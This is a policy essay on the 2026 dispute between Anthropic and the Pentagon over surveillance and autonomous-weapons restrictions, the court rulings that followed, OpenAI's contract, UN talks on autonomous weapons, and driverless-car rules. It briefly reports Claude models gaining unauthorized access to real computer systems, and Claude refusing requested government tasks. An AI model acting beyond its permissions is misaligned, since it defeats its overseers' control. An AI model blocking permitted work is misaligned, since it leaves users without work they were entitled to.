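In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

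### The reasons Anthropic gave

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei warned that powerful AI could combine these records automatically and at massive scale.

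He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He conceded that the country might come to need such weapons, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic did not consider these weapons wrong in themselves.

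In private, Amodei had separated the reasons for the two restrictions less clearly. From December to March, he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Judge Lin, Amodei argued in them that Claude's training and testing did not make it safe for either use. One worry about surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a defect that a better model could fix. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

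In a long public essay that January, however, he based both restrictions on principle. Lin describes him calling for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

Each restriction therefore had some support of both kinds, though the February statement sorted them more cleanly than the rest of the record does. The emails understandably emphasized reliability, since it is easier to tell a customer that your product might fail than that the customer might endanger democracy. But an official who had read only the emails could reasonably have expected a better model to remove both objections.

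### The case for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a vendor having the power to forbid those uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting lawsuits. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, made the argument more calmly, saying that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

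There are good reasons for elected officials, rather than vendors, to set these limits. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not a vendor's chief executive. If each vendor set its own limits, the rules of war would depend on which software the military used, and a company's board could change them at any time. The limits are also hard to apply in the field. If a drone swarm lost track of the tanks chosen as its targets, its commander would need to know whether the contract still allowed the attack.

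Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even if it was an offer of flexibility, a crew facing incoming missiles has no time to call Anthropic.

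The Pentagon's argument is stronger against the weapons restriction than against the surveillance one. Testing can partly settle whether a weapon works well enough, and the Pentagon has its own testing rules and senior review for autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows its model better, but the military knows the weapon, the mission and the enemy. But testing can't resolve an objection to mass surveillance, and limiting surveillance to what is lawful doesn't address the complaint that the law allows too much.

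The argument is also not enough to justify the Pentagon's later decision to penalize Anthropic for refusing. A buyer who finds a vendor's terms unacceptable can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in that meeting and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not defend the reliability of autonomous weapons. Anthropic came under pressure to lift the restriction even though nobody in the published negotiations seems to have offered a test result showing that Claude could now select targets safely.

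### What happens when the models are reliable

If frontier models become reliable enough and the guardrails exist, Anthropic will have to either allow fully autonomous weapons or find another reason to refuse. It has already granted that the country may need these weapons, so it could not easily claim that refusing had no drawbacks.

Amodei did not say what would count as reliable enough, and his statement includes no failure rate or test. The closest it comes to a human baseline is the "critical judgment" that he says professional troops exhibit every day, which would be hard to measure and which some troops probably lack. An autonomous weapon might make fewer identification errors than a frightened 20-year-old soldier and still be worse at recognizing that someone is trying to surrender.

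He also didn't say who would decide when the models are ready. Under the old terms Anthropic decided by default, because the restriction stayed until the company agreed to remove it. Anthropic would earn money by declaring its models ready, but it has built much of its reputation on caution. The Pentagon and its cloud providers have relevant evidence, because they already test each new Claude model before deployment and compare its answers with those of people. But the Pentagon is also the customer that wants fewer limits. Under "any lawful use", it would make the decision itself and could go ahead even when test results were doubtful.

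Greater capability has not settled whether AI models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Breaking into a computer takes considerable capability, but a model that does so without permission is a poor candidate for control of a weapon. In September, Anthropic still held that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Defense News.

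What Amodei meant by oversight is less clear. After the point about reliability, he added that "without proper oversight" fully autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon" to exercise the judgment that troops do. He introduced this as a separate objection, with the words "in addition", but it also depends on what the weapons can be relied on to do, so a weapon with better judgment would need less oversight.

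The oversight could mean limits on where a weapon may operate, a way to switch it off, or a review afterward. It can't mean a person approving each attack, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans "out of the loop entirely". Engineers and officers could supply the limits, the off switch and the review, and that would remove the objection too.

One reason for human oversight would still apply if the models became reliable. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their fellow citizens, but a government whose weapons always obey no longer needs the soldiers' consent. Improving the weapons makes this problem worse. *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), a commentary in the Deccan Chronicle, treats the human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a democratic safeguard. Amodei expressed a related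 fear in his January essay but left it out of the weapons passage in February. If Anthropic would still want a person involved after the models become reliable, it would do better to say so now, because a reason first given when the old one no longer applies will look like an excuse.

### Two designations and two courts

On the afternoon of February 27, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Formal letters followed on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

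Hegseth relied on two laws, so there were two letters. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and Lawfare describes how their procedures differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 law protecting the Pentagon's supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach of the law | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
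| Usual procedure | Inside the Pentagon, with no notice to the company | An interagency council, 30 days' notice and a chance to respond |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Hegseth invoked urgent national security grounds instead of giving the usual 30 days' notice under § 4713, so the exclusion took effect at once and Anthropic could contest it only afterward.

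Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the two wider bans in March and ruled against them in August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, although Michael had written that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted because it had been hostile in the press.

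Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company due process. She found any real fear of sabotage inconsistent with the "very close" email and with the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

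The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the § 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

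The Pentagon had told the appeals court that the two designations involved "different statutory authorities, different scopes, and different agency processes", according to MLex (2026). The designations do differ in these ways, but the judges also read similar facts differently. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusal of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority thought such refusals raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down during an operation, and that the president and the secretary should be the ones to balance the risks.

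Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But at the May hearing, the unreliability that had led Anthropic to refuse one use of Claude became an argument for excluding Claude altogether. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas worrying that the model "is still unpredictable" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

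On its own, that argument would exclude every frontier model, including the ones the Pentagon bought instead. Still, a company that defends a restriction by pointing to its own product's defects gives the other side material for that argument, which it doesn't do when it objects to surveillance on moral grounds.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as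 a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Even if Anthropic won completely in court, that work would not come back, since no judge has ordered the military to buy Claude.

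### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day Trump banned Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

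The contract's limit on weapons is much narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a given weapon, this clause doesn't prevent the system from directing it. Since Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets, the limit seems to matter mainly for weapons that lack a required approval.

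The Pentagon also writes the policy the contract refers to. OpenAI anticipated the worry that the Pentagon might change the rules, and answered that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the contract. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the published language and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent.

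The wording gives some support to OpenAI's view that the contract preserves the 2023 rules. The contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which more naturally means whatever the policy is at the time. On that reading, the weapons limit will change with each rewrite of the directive, and Trump has ordered yearly reviews. Even if OpenAI is right, the 2023 rules already allow autonomous weapons, and neither reading makes the clause the red line that OpenAI announced.

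OpenAI's technical safeguards probably protect more than this clause does. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them, and involves its own security-cleared staff. A cloud-only model can't run aboard a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still choose targets for a swarm of drones from a distant server as long as the link held. OpenAI is therefore wrong to infer that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons at all. It would be relying on its safety software and staff to notice such use.

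On March 2, OpenAI announced an addition to its surveillance terms but left the weapons clause unchanged. The new language prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data, which was the example Amodei had used. It still begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only deliberate surveillance, but it states the prohibition directly. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the services.

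This could suggest that a restriction based on principle is easier to defend. But OpenAI did not publish a reason for either red line, so it's hard to attribute the difference to the reasons behind them. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon had less to give up on surveillance. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, a stricter promise would have constrained the department little, while a firm ban on directing autonomous weapons would have constrained it more, because it was planning to buy many of them.

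### The White House rule for vendors

Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, turned the dispute into a general policy. The White House told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers companies' work as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

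Breaking Defense interprets the memorandum as telling the whole industry that the government wants help from every company except Anthropic. However, the NSA was using Claude Mythos, and the waiver would let it continue. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the contract clause requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

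The text is less direct than that. It concerns a vendor's *capability* to block or alter a system, and Lin found that Anthropic had none after delivering Claude. It is debatable whether a contractual promise counts as a capability to "prevent use". OpenAI's arrangement seems closer to the literal concern, because OpenAI runs the models on a cloud service and can update the software that blocks forbidden requests. The government agreed to that arrangement, which may satisfy the requirement of knowledge and approval. But the memorandum makes enforceable safeguards more suspect than unenforceable ones, which is an odd incentive for a company that takes its red lines seriously.

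These clauses apply regardless of why a vendor wants a limit. They apply equally to a company that withholds a model because it might hit the wrong target and to one that objects to the mission, even though the memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable.

### One demand, two restrictions

The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed by the same deadline, and when Anthropic refused, the penalties applied to the whole company. The D.C. Circuit likewise treated Anthropic's refusal to allow either use as one dispute over contract terms. The negotiations therefore don't show which reason for a restriction held up better. Anthropic has kept both restrictions but lost most of its classified work.

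This outcome is therefore no evidence that the principled restriction was safer. Its moral reason did not protect it from a customer who objected to vendors setting any limits. The more accommodating reason did not protect the weapons restriction either, even though it came with an offer of joint research and implied that the restriction would eventually end.

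## International talks on autonomous weapons: unreliability or human dignity

Anthropic gave one kind of reason for refusing autonomous weapons and another for refusing mass surveillance. Members of the international campaign against autonomous weapons give both kinds of reason for opposing them. They argue that the weapons will make mistakes a soldier would not, and that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes no mistakes.

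Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added one against lasers designed to blind people. Campaigners often cite it as a precedent because governments acted before such lasers had spread. But the objection to blinding lasers did not rest on unreliability, since a more accurate laser would have been worse.

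### Whether machines can obey the laws of war

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the early case for a ban in their November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Its legal core was an argument about performance:

1. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. They also prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality.
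2. Many fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, so telling them apart often means reading their intentions.
3. Judging proportionality means weighing very different things against each other, in situations that no programmer could list in advance.
4. Machines lack the understanding that these judgments require and are unlikely to acquire it.
5. Fully autonomous weapons would therefore break the law, so governments should ban them before anyone builds them.

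The report illustrated the problem with a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognize that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third person charging.

The claim that machines are unlikely to acquire this understanding is a forecast, and it would have to stay true to justify a permanent ban. It already looks doubtful in the case of the mother and her children. A current AI model could probably describe what was happening in a video of the scene, though doing so aboard a drone, through smoke and against an enemy trying to fool it, is much harder.

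The forecast is harder to disprove for proportionality, because a machine's judgment of it is hard to test. If experienced military lawyers disagree about whether destroying a radar justifies killing three civilians, there is no agreed answer to check the machine against. Testers could only measure how often it agrees with the lawyers. This makes it equally hard to prove that a machine can judge proportionality and that it can't.

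Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already argued that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It also doesn't act out of panic or revenge. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

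His human baseline was real soldiers rather than ideal ones. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines surveyed agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported having mistreated non-combatants themselves.

If Arkin is right, the performance argument for a ban becomes an argument against it. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in two of every 100 engagements and machines do so in one. Over 10,000 engagements, a ban on the machines would lead to 100 more wrongful attacks. Someone who supported the ban only to protect civilians should therefore oppose it.

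Supporters of a ban have a good reply even if Arkin is right about the technology. Robots make attacking cheaper and less dangerous for the attacker, so armies may attack more often. If the error rate halves but the number of attacks triples, civilians suffer 50 percent more wrongful attacks. An army could also switch the ethical governor off. But these are empirical predictions, and good evidence could overturn them.

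Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban, at least until researchers had found out whether the technology could reduce civilian deaths. A moratorium fits the performance argument better than a permanent ban because it can end when the evidence changes.

Human Rights Watch has moved from arguing that machines can't obey the law to arguing that nobody has shown that a given machine will. Its *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (June 2026) warned that armies were adopting AI faster than they could test it, that the battlefield had become "a testing ground", and that the opacity of AI systems limits what tests can establish. This argument is harder for technical progress to overcome, because even a more capable weapon would still have to be properly tested.

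### Sparrow on responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates here are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
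3. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they warned users that the machine might choose wrongly, and they could not control its choices anyway.
4. Blaming the commander would be unfair because the order to launch did not determine what the machine chose to attack.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it.
6. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

The argument's weak point is its treatment of the commander, who could be responsible for the risk of launching a weapon with a known failure rate, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing shells knowing that some go astray. Simpson and Müller develop a version of this objection. They hold that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that regulating its design is therefore a public duty.

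Sparrow can reply that a shell doesn't choose its target. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less the commander's order explains what happened, and at some point blaming the commander is like blaming a parent for a grown child's crimes.

That reply works only for a machine whose choices its users can't foresee. If testing shows that a weapon behaves predictably, the result can again be traced to the decision to launch it, and the commander can fairly be blamed. Sparrow's argument therefore depends partly on the machine's unpredictability, so better engineering could weaken it.

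### Asaro on dignity and human judgment

Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), tried to supply a ground for a ban that would not depend on the state of the technology. He started from human rights law:

1. Everyone has a right to life, which others may override only under narrow conditions.
2. Deciding whether those conditions hold requires judgment by someone who can understand the reasons for and against the killing, much as a trial requires a judge or jury.
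3. A machine can calculate but can't exercise that judgment.
4. A killing that no person has judged to be justified is arbitrary, even if a person would have reached the same decision.
5. People therefore have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that it is legitimate "in each and every case".

According to the dignity argument, a person killed by an algorithm suffers a wrong beyond death, because nobody considered whether that person should die.

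One objection to the dignity argument is that war has always killed people whom nobody considered individually. Gunners who shell a trench don't know who is in it. It is also unclear whether a soldier who kills out of hatred respects the victim's dignity more than a machine does, and most victims would presumably care much more about not dying than about dignity.

Asaro's defenders can answer that an officer at least decided that shelling this trench at this time was justified. Nobody makes such a decision about a man whom a drone finds on its own six hours after launch. On this view, a human must judge the particular attack but need not know each victim.

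The answer is good, but it supports something narrower than a ban on machines that select targets. It counts heavily against a drone that hunts people across a wide area for a day, but much less against a ship's defenses that an officer switches on for ten minutes to stop incoming missiles. Asaro's phrase, "in each and every case", would seem to rule out the ship's defenses too if the attack came from piloted aircraft.

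### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted to separate contingent objections, which better machines might answer, from objections in principle. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they offered two of the latter.

One argument against autonomous weapons is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. It takes abilities such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact as morally important. On this view, a robot can't have these abilities even in principle, so building one to replicate moral judgment is a mistake.

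This objection looks less secure than it did in 2015, because modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following a written list of moral rules. Purves and his colleagues could reply that a learned program still doesn't perceive or imagine anything. But if its judgments matched those of thoughtful people in every case anyone tried, the disagreement would be about what happens inside the machine and would no longer give a reason to expect bad decisions.

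Their other argument grants the machine perfect judgment:

1. Someone who takes a life ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons, even when it does exactly what those reasons recommend.
3. Something is therefore morally missing from its killings, however well it chooses.

They supported this by comparing the machine with a soldier who obeys every rule but enlisted because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would rather send a different soldier, even if he would shoot the same people.

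A critic can object that only the commander needs the right reasons, since we don't require a rifle to have good motives. The reply is that a rifle doesn't choose its target. A stronger objection is that many people would send the hateful soldier if he would make half as many mistakes. Purves and his colleagues accept that other reasons could outweigh the one their argument gives against autonomous weapons.

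Technical progress could weaken even the argument best protected against it, that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons. The argument would still apply to a perfect weapon, but the more civilian lives the weapon saved, the harder it would be to justify a ban on that basis alone.

### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It objected both to weapons that apply force with no human control and to a person simply pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. The phrase caught on partly because it suits both people who worry about errors and people who worry about dignity.

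The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in 2018. In their account, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it, and if its actions trace back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Engineers can work on the first condition, but the second will always require a person, and fewer people may qualify if a system is more capable but more opaque.

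The Holy See takes the most clearly principled position of the main participants. Pope Francis told the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Leo's wording is less strict, because humans could oversee a machine that makes the decision. The Vatican also submitted a position paper to the November conference in Geneva, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

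The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues from both unreliability and human dignity. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, which is a capability-based restriction. It also recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, for ethical and legal reasons, and limits on the targets, duration and location of use for all other autonomous weapons.

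By August 2026, the ICRC's case for protecting people rested mostly on predictions of error and misuse. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), filed that month, the ICRC said it was hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police might use them and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

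The rule it proposed, however, would prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, regardless of how well the weapon works. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. A manufacturer couldn't escape such a ban by showing that its sensors recognize surrender 99.9 percent of the time, but a government could cite those sensors to argue that the ban was no longer justified.

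In public the Red Cross relies more on principle. Its joint appeal with the UN secretary-general in August warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC's December post on its law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), states the principle in its title. Talking to diplomats about risk is sensible, because a government that doesn't share the moral view may still worry about unlawful attacks. But it has the same drawback as Anthropic's emails to the Pentagon, which is that the other side may conclude that better technology would settle the matter.

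The United States favors voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its domestic standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows weapons that choose their own targets. In 2018 it gave the Geneva talks a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons, which was essentially Arkin's argument. The American position therefore also rests on what the weapons can do, but the United States treats capability as a reason to permit them.

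Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and, as JURIST reports, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Neither argument depends on unreliability or human dignity. Most participating governments answer that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign's main coalition, counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Those states include some that care about dignity, some that worry about accidents, and probably some that mainly fear the armies of richer countries.

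### Reliability and control in the drafts

In 2023, the CCW's members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate, which mentions neither reliability nor human control.

The experts' drafts came to include both. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It calls for realistic testing and limits on the duration, area and number of attacks. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the draft also required the weapons' targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable.

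The December draft says human control "is needed to ensure" that the weapon's use complies with international law. Read literally, this makes human control a means to lawful attacks, so a government whose weapons complied just as well without it could argue that it was no longer needed. The draft also contains some firmer language. It tells states to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics, and says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

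That last clause is the closest the drafts come to Sparrow's question, though it doesn't answer it. Governments can make a commander legally responsible for whatever a weapon does, but Sparrow was asking whether that would be fair.

Delegations found it easier to agree that weapons should be reliable than to agree on how reliable. In a machine-made transcript of the last drafting session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine called the criteria of predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user of a weapon would want both. Australia wanted to insert "adequately" before such terms, and Britain preferred "sufficiently". Singapore noted that some delegations still questioned what standard the text required. None of these proposals gave a number, so "adequately" is as undefined as the Pentagon's "acceptable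 levels".

The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that some phrases on human control and protection had been dropped. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

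The report's definition also leaves unclear which parts make up the weapon. It covers a "combination" of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and software, the parts that find and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance exactly which combination was the weapon or, presumably, which one to test for reliability.

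So far, more of the provisions in the drafts have come from the argument about performance than from the argument about dignity. That isn't surprising, since armies can agree to test weapons without giving up much, whereas a ban on targeting people would take away something that some of them want. The July draft contained no such ban. It also omitted an earlier limit, which the Red Cross wanted restored, that allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The provisions based on performance regulate the weapons but don't bring the campaign much closer to the ban it asked for in 2012.

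### The decision of November 21, 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. During the conference, the Red Cross urged them in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) to preserve human control. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On November 21, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the experts are to recommend one after drafting it. According to JURIST, treaty negotiations did not start because of opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

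The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The delay affects the two arguments differently. By the end of 2028 the weapons will probably be better at recognizing targets, which will give governments that want them more evidence against the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. This improvement won't undermine any premise of the argument from dignity, but armies may already own the weapons by then. The states that want a ban could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty wouldn't need Russian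 or American consent, but it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined.

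## Removing the human driver from automated vehicles

Regulators required a person at the wheel of automated vehicles because software could not yet drive safely enough. This capability-based restriction had little other justification. Hardly anyone thinks that a car wrongs its passengers by steering itself, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons can argue that a machine wrongs the people it kills, however accurate it is. Regulators have since relaxed the requirement, and cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, so there is unusually good evidence about what happened next.

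California first required automated vehicles to carry a safety driver, a person who must take over when the system fails, and then relaxed this rule in steps.

### The stages in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls the testing and deployment of automated vehicles. Companies that want to charge passengers also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

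| Stage | Person in the vehicle | What the company had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, from 2014 | A trained safety driver | $5 million in insurance, driver training, its own earlier tests, and reports of crashes and of failures that made the driver take over |
| Driverless testing, from 2018 | Nobody | A certificate that the vehicle could operate without a driver, a link to a remote operator, and a plan for police and firefighters |
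| Paid driverless service, 2022–23 | Nobody but passengers | A DMV permit, a passenger safety plan and regular data |
| Revised rules, 2026 | A safety driver at first, then nobody | A minimum number of test miles in each phase and a written case that the vehicle is safe |

To get the DMV permit needed for paid service, a company had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The state did not set a maximum crash rate or specify what test results were good enough. A company that stood to earn money from driverless cars therefore decided whether they were safe enough, although the DMV could refuse, restrict or suspend a permit.

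The commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, at night on a limited set of San Francisco streets. In August 2023 it voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo, Google's sister company, charge for rides across the city at any hour. San Francisco's fire department had complained that stalled cars were getting in the way of its crews. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favor but conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

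### Watching a car that rarely fails

A safety driver is useful only if a person can watch a machine drive and react in time when it makes a mistake. Psychologists had reason to doubt that people could do this long before anyone built an automated car. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

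In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave people several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed about 80 percent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed the same.

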